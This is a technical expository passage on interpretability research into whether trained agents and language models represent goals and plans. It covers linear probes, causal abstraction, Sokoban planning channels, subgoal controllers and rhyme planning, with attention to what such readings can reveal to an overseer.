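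Goals and beliefs can also fit an agent's behaviour without being needed to produce it. Richens and colleagues point out that classic theorems about rational choice can assign a goal and a model of the world to a policy that picks its actions at random, though such a policy needs neither.

The difference matters once conditions change. The summary "Has the key, then door open, then at the exit" is correct for all 540 shortest runs, even if the agent has only learned to go to keys. The earlier test of opening the door in advance would answer the question only for that case. Researchers have to examine the agent's network to find out whether the agent represents the key as a step towards the door.

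## Finding a plan inside a trained network: Sokoban

In some of the most detailed attempts to find an abstraction inside an agent's network, researchers read and then changed the activations of networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Two studies from 2025 found that such a network stores its future moves and revises them before acting, although nobody designed it to plan.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

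A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. Suppose $g$ is the list of activations at some point in the network, and the concept has several possible values, such as "door open" and "door locked". The probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each value $k$ and calculates a score:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

For each possible value, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It predicts the value with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on recorded runs in which they know the right answer, then test the probe on new runs. The network itself stays the same.

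Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could work out almost any fact about the grid, even from activations that merely copied the input. Its success would therefore reveal little about the network. A linear probe can compute much less on its own. As a further check, researchers can train a second probe on the raw input. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has probably computed the concept.

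Even then, a successful probe doesn't show that the network is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but continuing the sequence requires no plan.

The network may also contain information that it never uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models completing a rhyming couplet. They trained probes to predict the second line's last word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In the largest models of three families, these activations contained clear information about the coming rhyme.

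Ma and Rui then ran each model on a first line with a different rhyme and copied the activations at the line break into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models relied on the last word of the first line instead. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but the difference between the models is much larger.

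An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations. Researchers can copy in activations from another run, or add a vector that pushes the activations towards a different value of a concept, which is called steering. Both methods test whether changing a representation is enough to change the behaviour. To test whether the network needs the representation, researchers remove it, for instance by setting the activations to zero, which is called ablation.

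### When a description matches a network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The theory it develops, also called causal abstraction, gives an exact condition for a description to match a network. It treats the description as a small program whose variables each have a counterpart in the network. Changing a variable in the program must lead to the same result as changing its counterpart in the network.

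Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the description and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ maps $i$ to the corresponding change to the description, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the description's terms. The equation must hold for every intervention in a chosen set.

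One description of the grid agent has two variables, "has the key" and "door open". While the agent is left of the wall, it goes to the door if either variable is true, and otherwise to the key. Suppose the agent is in the middle row without the key, which is directly above it, and the door is to its right. It moves up in a first run, where the door is locked, and right in a second run, where the door is open.

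A researcher now copies part of the second run's activations into the first run:

| Counterpart copied | Value in the first run | Value in the second run | Move the description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Door open" | False | True | Right |
| "Has the key" | False | False | Up |

The description passes only if the network makes both of these moves, and also makes the predicted moves for other pairs of runs. If copying "has the key" also turned the agent right, that part of the network would encode more than whether the agent has the key. The swaps could also show that a network had memorised a move for every situation and had no separate part for each fact, even if it behaved as the description predicts in ordinary runs.

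Networks tend to spread information over many neurons, so a variable in the description rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between runs, convert the numbers back into activations and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that these swaps produce the results the description predicts.

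Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that is given two pairs of objects. It has to determine whether the objects in the first pair are the same, whether those in the second pair are the same, and whether the two answers agree. Earlier work found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the first two answers. The researchers could find both after applying a rotation, a simple linear map, to the layer's activations.

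### The objection that flexible maps fit anything

A map trained to pass the test might pass even if the network doesn't use the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

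The result is possible because, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify each input and assign whatever values the algorithm needs. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues found matches even in untrained networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most complex map made over 80% of swaps succeed in a network with random weights. They also tested whether language models could name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Complex maps reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. By the same method, a researcher could probably find matches for the key and the door in an untrained grid agent.

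One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language models, linear maps became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout. This suggests that linear maps reveal more about the network, but Sutter and colleagues have no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly, and some evidence indicates they don't.

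Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The learned map mostly failed on test sentences containing names absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues make this kind of generalisation central to their answer. They accept that even a contrived map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives someone precise control over the output. But they argue that a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new circumstances, which a map that works only on familiar inputs does not.

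This seems the better reply for anyone who wants to oversee an agent, because we looked inside the agent to learn how it would behave when conditions change. But it means that passing the swap test once is not enough.

Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*. They examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. If the model stores whether to carry a one, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They trained a linear map that made many such swaps succeed, which would normally count as finding the stored carry.

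The map had instead combined two unrelated directions in the activations. One direction differed between sums with and without a carry, and the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model did not need these directions to add, though it isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. An ablation can expose a false match that passes the swap test.

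### Sokoban and a network that repeats its steps

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player therefore has to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with an eight-by-eight grid, four boxes and four targets.

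The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The layers use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position. Each square's numbers therefore depend on those of its neighbours, and information about a square can stay in the corresponding part of the memory.

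The network is also recurrent, meaning it carries its memory from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times. These repetitions, called ticks, give it nine rounds of computation per move.

DRC agents are model-free, meaning that their designers gave them no separate component for predicting what their actions will do, but they behave as if they plan. They can outperform agents that search with an explicit model, and they solve more puzzles when they get extra time before the first move.

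Many definitions of planning require an explicit model, so Bush and colleagues use a broader one. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They look for evidence of each part.

### Two concepts for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan for a game on a grid would consist of facts about individual squares. They chose two concepts:

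- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto this square later in the run and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label a square only after the run had ended. Each probe predicted a square's value using only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 others.

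For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could get a high percentage right without learning anything. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which weights all five values equally. The probes did far better than baseline probes that used the raw picture of the board, and they did well in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped them, but it helped the baseline probes considerably. The network had apparently already gathered the relevant information into each square's own numbers.

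The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though some have a gap or another flaw. An observer can therefore see, many moves ahead, where the agent is likely to push each box. In some examples, the network first represents a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one when the direct route turns out to be blocked. In others, it switches a box to a different target. The routes seem to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several growing at once.

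These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues selected the examples by eye. To measure the process, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 runs, which gave the network 15 extra ticks in each run. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over those ticks, so the network's representation of the future was still developing while the board stayed the same.

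The rising score shows that the stored routes come to agree more closely with what the agent later does. The researchers interpret this as an improving plan, though agreement could also rise with a bad plan. They also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more readable routes also tended to solve more additional puzzles when they had time to think, which gives the interpretation some support.

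### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the stored routes influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's weights for the value they wanted to the network's memory of a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short route and the weights for the direction of travel on the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the whole puzzle by the long route. The routes were for the agent in one set of puzzles and for a box in the other.

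Each set had 200 puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent route, probe | Agent route, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control because they often worked. For agent routes, the standard deviation of their success rate across five sets was more than 30 percentage points in every layer, so some sets must have diverted the agent fairly often. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest for box routes in the third, where random vectors almost never succeeded.

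The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent completed the rest. This is more informative than the agent's avoidance of the short route, which the intervention had directly marked as unused. In the examples the researchers show, probes read the new route from the network's memory after the intervention, which suggests that it changed the plan and not just the next move.

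This evidence also avoids part of the objection to flexible maps. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to predict the agent's behaviour in ordinary runs, so no training adjusted the weights to make the interventions work. But they did not specify a complete algorithm and compare it with the network, as causal abstraction requires. They showed that certain changes to the plan have the expected effects, but not how the network produces the plan.

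### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how the plan is built, using another trained network of the same design. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers stored for a square belongs to a channel, which holds one number for every square on the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. With three layers, the network has 96 channels, which the researchers inspected by hand and sorted into groups:

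| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future moves of a box | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move only | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Short-term channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels hold moves further ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's move until the first box has passed. The move then appears in a short-term channel.

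The researchers also tried to change the agent's next move by altering individual channels. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves where it was.

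Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to weights on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well while relying partly on the wrong channels. Bush and colleagues achieved 98.8% in the third layer, but they used specially designed puzzles and judged the whole route, so the 20.7% is not directly comparable. The difference still shows how much a steering result can depend on the test.

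Changing the channels for the next move worked over 98% of the time, the highest success rate. This result is the least informative about planning, because those channels only pass on a decision the network has already made.

### How the network builds and prunes a route

The path channels make it possible to examine the weights that connect them. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between. The plan needs a high number in the "push right" channel on the box's square and on the two squares after it. In simplified form, the network builds it as follows:

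1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets raise the "push right" number on the box's square and on the square just before the target.
2. Another kernel extends the route forwards from the box by one square, and a similar one extends it backwards from the target, until the two parts meet.
3. Negative signals at the target and at walls stop the route from continuing past them.

The researchers call the kernels in the second step plan extension kernels. Some continue a route in a straight line, and weaker ones add a turn, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Each extension corresponds to where a box would be after one push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game, even though its designers didn't give it one.

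The same kernels can remove a route. If a wall blocks the way, the network puts a negative number at that point, and the kernels spread it back along the route towards the box. The blocked route fades, and another can take its place. This resembles backtracking in an ordinary search program, which leaves a dead end and tries a different branch.

When two routes for a box are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the strongest remains active. To test this, the researchers removed the connections between "push down" and "push right" in a puzzle with two such routes, and both routes stayed active.

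The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the kernels extend all routes at a similar speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues find that the path channels don't record a route's length or total step penalty, and they used their understanding of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so an observer might say that the agent took the shorter route to save steps. This explanation is plausible and usually predicts the right move, but it does not accurately describe how the network selects a route.

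They also used the mechanism to extend what the agent could do. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which keeps long routes stable, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. This was a single puzzle, but it is the kind of evidence Geiger and colleagues ask for, because the explanation held in a situation far from the one in which the researchers found it.

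### What the network needs in order to plan

Labels based on inspection could be wrong, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested them with ablations. At each step they set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. The channel could still respond to the board but could not carry a plan from one step to the next.

| Channels ablated | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
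|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The first two results are not a fair comparison on their own, because removing 59 channels should do more damage than removing 37. In the third result, the same number of channels was removed in each case, and losing path channels was still about four times as harmful.

The explanation is incomplete. Removing the 37 other channels reduced performance by a tenth, and the researchers found no pattern for 21 of them. Some of those channels could contribute to decisions in ways nobody has described. An overseer who read only the path channels would see most of what the agent intends but might miss some of it.

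The researchers trained four other networks from different random starting points. Using a simple automatic method to label channels, they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in these networks, so the main findings do not depend on one network.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. That claim depends on treating the path channels as a measure of how good each route is. This is partly reasonable, because the numbers in these channels spread back from targets and obstacles and affect which route the network chooses, but they do not represent the reward the agent was trained on.

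### A plan of moves in a network shaped like the board

The two studies make a strong case that an agent with no explicit model can learn to plan. The probes, steering, ablations and weight analysis all support the same account, and each makes up for a weakness in another. Researchers can also read the plan many moves ahead, which none of the summaries fitted to an agent's behaviour can guarantee.

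On present evidence, the arrows are an abstraction found inside the network, but they form a plan of individual moves rather than a hierarchy of skills. A person looking at them will naturally group them into tasks such as "push this box to that target", but neither study found a part of the network that represents such a task as one unit. The observer therefore seems to add the grouping, although the unexplained channels might represent it.

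The lack of hierarchy has an advantage for oversight. A plan that marks every square would show in advance that the route goes over the vase, if someone thought to check, whereas a trace of options would not. The plan would not show whether the agent represents the vase.

Sokoban also suits this method unusually well. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for facts about each square and could draw the results as a map. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, but both are games on a grid. These results leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan. Transformers process sequences and have no built-in memory laid out like a board, so finding subgoals in them takes different methods.

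### Tests from 2026

Choosing which concepts to probe for is a large part of the work, as a recent experiment illustrates. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it formed internal plans. The teams had no access to the web or to the original results by Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung had divided that original work into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 8.33 of them on average.

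The teams were good at finding concepts that can be read from the network, but weaker at using them to intervene on it or to explain how the plan forms. They missed that the network searches from both the boxes and the targets. Other AI systems recovered less than a fifth of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts early on. Someone who probes this network for the wrong concepts could easily conclude that it has no plan.

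Route planning offers a clearer test of whether the results extend beyond Sokoban. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) examined three networks that look for the shortest tour through a set of points, choosing one point at a time. The researchers trained probes to predict which points each network would choose several steps later.

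In a network called LEHD, the researchers could use the probes to read several future choices. They took the network's second-ranked choice for the next point and worked out how the tour would continue from there. They then strengthened the representations of points two to five steps along that tour, leaving those of the two candidates for the next step unchanged. This shifted the network's preference towards its second-ranked choice. The representations of later points therefore influence the next choice, although a shift in preference is weaker evidence than the complete change of route in Sokoban.

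The other two networks, AM and POMO, mostly follow a fixed geometric pattern. POMO moves clockwise around its starting point and AM moves anticlockwise, and both repeatedly go back and forth between the outer and inner points. The pattern works reasonably well on the evenly scattered points used in training but poorly when the points form clusters.

AM and POMO learned by reinforcement learning, while LEHD learned from example solutions, so reinforcement learning does not reliably produce a plan. LEHD also redoes most of its computation at each step, whereas AM and POMO do most of theirs once at the start, and this comparison can't establish which difference matters. An observer could describe all three networks as "planning a short tour", but that description would be misleading for two of them.

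In language models too, information that a probe can read may not determine what the model does. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. Training reorganised how their middle layers represented the turn, and probes could read this information perfectly. But steering the activations along the reorganised direction did not by itself determine the move.

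## Finding and steering subgoals inside sequence models

The plan inside the Sokoban network consists of individual moves. Sequence models, which many current agents use, predict the next item in a series from the items before it, and can form goals that last many steps. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found such goals in models trained mainly to predict an agent's next action, then used them as skills for learning harder tasks.

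### Why predicting moves involves guessing goals

Suppose a model learns from recordings of experts who head for either a red cell or a blue one. The red cell is directly above the starting point, so experts going there always move up. The blue cell is up and to the right, so experts going there move up half the time and right half the time. Both goals are equally common, and the recordings don't include goal labels.

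If an expert's first move is up, the probability that the goal is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After a second move up it is 4/5, and the best prediction gives another move up a probability of 0.9. In general, the best prediction is an average over the possible goals $g$, weighted by how likely each one is given the observations so far:

$$p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_g p(g \mid o_{1:t})\, p(a_t \mid o_t, g)$$

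A model that predicts well must approximate this average, and estimating the goal helps it do so, even though its training data doesn't label goals. But it may not store the estimate in a form that people can find.

### Tasks made of coloured cells

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for such estimates in two versions of a task in which an agent must step on coloured cells in a set order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the run, and the only reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence. The positions of the colours, the walls and the agent are random in each run.

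| | Grid world | Simulated four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 by 7 cells | 4 by 4 cells |
| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Actions | Moves in four directions | Forces at eight joints |
| Longest run | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| One subgoal | A particular pair of colours in order | One colour |
| Training tasks | Sequences of three subgoals | Sequences of three subgoals |
| Test task | One sequence of six subgoals | One sequence of four subgoals |

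The test sequences are longer than the training sequences, and every step from one subgoal to the next is new. For example, the robot has to go from colour 0 to colour 1, which no training task required.

The researchers trained a transformer on recordings of experts in the grid and a recurrent network on recordings of the robot. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels. The models also learned to predict the next observation. When this objective had very little weight, some models failed to form usable subgoals, though the researchers suspect this is specific to their environment.

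### Reading the current subgoal

At each time step, these models keep a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 256 entries in this study. Each layer reads the list and adds the result of its computation to it. The list therefore carries information from input to output, and researchers can inspect it between any two layers. The symbol $e_{t,l}$ denotes the list at time step $t$ and layer $l$.

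Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict which of the grid's four subgoals an expert was pursuing. The probes assigned the correct subgoal a higher probability as the expert's moves provided more evidence for it.

The probes' accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would be right 25% of the time. A probe on the early layers also has access to the current observation, so the rise indicates that the model computes the subgoal.

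An accuracy of 50% is low for monitoring an agent, but even a perfect observer would often guess wrong at first, because different subgoals can begin with the same moves. Without knowing a perfect observer's accuracy, we can't easily tell how much of the available information the model captures.

### Steering with a linear controller

To test whether changing the subgoal changes the behaviour, the researchers gave each subgoal a controller, a matrix $U$ that modifies the residual stream at one layer:

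$$e_{t,l} \leftarrow e_{t,l} + U_t\, e_{t,l}$$

The steering in the Sokoban study added the same vector whatever the network was doing. Here, the change depends on the current activations, so one controller can have different effects in different situations. In the grid, each controller measures 16 quantities in the residual stream and uses them to set how much of each of 16 fixed patterns to add.

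The researchers froze the model's weights and trained each controller to improve the model's predictions of what experts do while pursuing that controller's subgoal. They then switched the controllers on in the order the test task required. The agents completed these new sequences of subgoals with a high success rate in both environments, without retraining.

The controllers learned to produce the desired behaviour, unlike the Sokoban probes, which learned only to predict it. A controller could therefore have added an ability instead of using one the model already had. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each controller is a linear map trained for only 200 updates, and the controllers worked in sequences that were absent from both their training data and the model's. Still, the probes and controllers were trained separately, so they may rely on different information.

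### Why the middle layer works best

Probes can read the subgoal from the middle of the network to the end, although they became less accurate near the last layer in the models with the most training. But controllers work best near the middle.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a move. "Go to red" can mean moving left in one layout, moving up in another, or taking a detour round a wall. A controller in the middle layers can change the subgoal and leave the later layers to compute the right move. Near the last layer, the model has already mostly computed the move, so a controller there would have to work out the route itself, which is too complex for a linear map. A controller near the first layer is presumably less effective because later layers can still replace its subgoal with one inferred from the agent's past moves.

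The researchers offer this as an intuitive explanation and didn't test it directly, but it fits findings from language models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that middle layers show stronger evidence of turning information about particular tokens into general rules, while outer layers mostly preserve and pass on information. Correcting an agent's subgoal may therefore require intervening at an earlier layer than the one where the subgoal is easiest to read.

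### A metacontroller that finds subgoals without labels

The controllers so far depend on someone knowing the subgoals and when they change. To remove that requirement, Kobayashi and colleagues built a metacontroller, a second network that reads the frozen model's activations and generates controllers for it. During training it works in four steps:

1. It condenses the activations from an entire recorded run into a summary.
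2. At each time step, an encoder uses the summary, the current activations and a memory of earlier ones to propose a controller code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers. It draws the code from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$.
3. A switching gate $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the proposal replaces the previous code.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$, which modifies the residual stream at the middle layer.

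The gate combines the two codes as follows:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

If one entry of the old code is 2 and its proposed replacement is 10, a gate of 0 keeps 2, a gate of 1 switches to 10, and a gate of 0.1 gives 2.8. If the gate stays at 0 for 20 steps, the same controller runs for 20 steps. The gate works much like an option's termination function.

The encoder needs information about future steps because an expert's first moves towards red may be identical to those towards green. The gate uses only past and present information, so it can also control switching during a live run.

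The metacontroller learns by minimising

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the expert's actions. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the proposal's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on that difference. If $\alpha$ were zero, the encoder could encode just the expert's next action at every step, and the codes would not have to represent anything longer than one action.

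The loss has no explicit penalty for switching codes, but its penalty for departing from the standard distribution still favours holding a code. While the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can use the standard distribution and incur no penalty. If a useful proposal has a mean of 2 in one entry and otherwise matches the standard distribution, its penalty is $2\alpha$. Sending it once and holding it for ten steps incurs $2\alpha$ in total, while sending it again at every step incurs $20\alpha$.

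After training, the gate stayed close to 0 for most of a run and jumped close to 1 when the expert's subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect". They illustrate it with three runs from each environment, and in a later analysis they judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals, so their description is less precise than a measured score.

The codes are less reliable than their timing. The researchers let the robot act on random codes, noted which code was active when it reached each colour, and used those codes in new layouts. Switching to a "go to blue" code on the 30th step raised the share of runs that reached the target from 23% to 36%. For the untrained move from colour 0 to colour 1, the right code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

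These increases show that the codes keep some of their meaning in new situations. They probably understate how well the best codes work, because the collection method was noisy. But in nearly two thirds of the runs with a code active, the robot still failed to reach the colour the code was named after.

### Why the model has to stay frozen

When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the model together, the switches no longer matched the subgoals. For most values of $\alpha$, the gate opened only once, at the start, much as option learning can collapse to one option that runs for the whole task. This is probably because a model that is still training can learn to produce the entire run from a single code describing it. A frozen model can't learn this, so the metacontroller has to use the subgoals the model already responds to.

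Kobayashi and colleagues examined this by varying $\alpha$ and comparing the information in the codes with the error in predicting actions. With a frozen model, slightly more information greatly improved prediction at one point, and there the switches matched the subgoals. A wide range of $\alpha$ values led to this solution. Joint training produced no comparable jump.

In the robot experiment, the structure was lost even though joint training started from an already trained model, so the model must stay frozen after the first stage of training for the structure to survive. This is good evidence that the frozen model's activations contain the division into subgoals and that the metacontroller did not simply impose it. The sudden switches, however, come from the metacontroller's gate. The probes show that the model's estimate of the subgoal strengthens more gradually, as evidence arrives.

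### Internal reinforcement learning

The test tasks are very hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the trained model samples its actions one by one, it completes the sequence about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from.

Internal reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose controller codes instead of actions. This policy replaces the encoder, which needs future data, and uses only the past. The reward at the end of the run changes only the policy, and everything else stays frozen. The policy reads the residual stream and picks a code, which the decoder turns into a controller. The model then acts under that controller until the gate opens and the policy picks another code.

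This makes success by chance more likely. In the grid, if each random code led reliably to one of the four subgoals with equal probability, a sequence of six codes would be right on average once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts. Real codes are less reliable, but there are far fewer choices to get right.

Internal reinforcement learning also makes a success easier to learn from. Ordinary training has to spread credit for the final reward across every action, and the random variation in those actions makes each update noisier. Kobayashi and colleagues show mathematically that internal reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in noise if the codes are compact and last a long time.

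They compared it with four alternatives. For each method, they trained 30 agents, three for each of ten pretrained models, and looked at the median result after up to a million runs of the task.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions | Failed to learn |
| A metacontroller that picks a new code at every step | Relatively high success at first, but failed to improve |
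| A metacontroller trained together with the model | Success stayed close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method for dividing demonstrations into segments | Success stayed close to zero |

The version that picked a new code at every step explored well enough to earn some rewards but could not learn from them. This suggests that holding a code for many steps matters for learning in these tasks, as well as for exploration. Nachum and colleagues, by contrast, found that hierarchy helped their simulated robots mainly by improving exploration.

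The advantage is less general than the table suggests. Each environment had only one test sequence, built from the same subgoals as the training tasks. The robot's success rates are relative to the expert's 70% success rate, so a score of 100% would mean success in 70% of runs. The metacontroller also needed clean demonstrations, although the model itself tolerated experts that sometimes moved at random. For the robot, the researchers recorded new runs without the expert's usual random variation, and the ordinary agent did not train on these.

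Once the new policy controls the agent, the codes help select its actions, so the abstraction found inside the network is now built into the agent. An observer can record which code is active and when it changes, but the codes, like other discovered options, have no names.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding readable features in a network. It learns to reconstruct the activations at one time step from a small number of features, each ideally with a single meaning. It processes each time step separately, and training it doesn't change what the network does.

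A metacontroller, by contrast, carries its code from one step to the next and learns by changing the model's activations to improve its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that this probably makes it better suited to controlling a model, and that it could uncover interpretable, long-lasting interventions. They base this argument on how the two methods work and did not test one against the other.

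Results from a language model give some support to one part of the argument. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) divided a sample of reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B into labelled stretches. On average, a label lasted two or three tokens with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, 4.6 with one trained to be consistent over time, and 7.3 with the paper's own method.

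Longer stretches under one label were not necessarily more meaningful. The time-consistent autoencoder's labels mixed phases of reasoning, such as delivering the answer, with types of token, such as lists of numbers, and the switches between labels did not match the changes of phase.

### Planned rhymes in language models

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues presented evidence from inside a chess-playing network that it had learned to look ahead. Ma and Rui cite this as one reason to ask whether language models do something similar when they write freely. Most of the evidence for language models so far comes from poetry, where the rhyme is a goal the model must reach several words later.

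*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, which Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and it wrote a line comparing his hunger to "a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, its activations contained components for "rabbit".

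When the researchers suppressed these components, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often. The middle of the line changed too: the hunger became "a powerful habit" and the comparison disappeared. So the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. However, this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model, and the method takes a lot of resources to repeat.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in two different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and added it at a single position at the end of a new first line. The models usually switched to the new rhyme, and most did so about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

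Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the second line prepared for the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word, then having each model supply the last word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme at similar rates. The researchers conclude that models with as few as a billion parameters plan ahead.

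*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But with steering still on, the model reached the new rhyme equally often whether it was given the original line or the steered line, each without its last word, so the earlier words of the steered line had done little to prepare for the rhyme.

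The same models showed clearer planning over short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this kind of task consistently. Switching off its features for the planned word made it less likely to choose "an" where "an" was correct.

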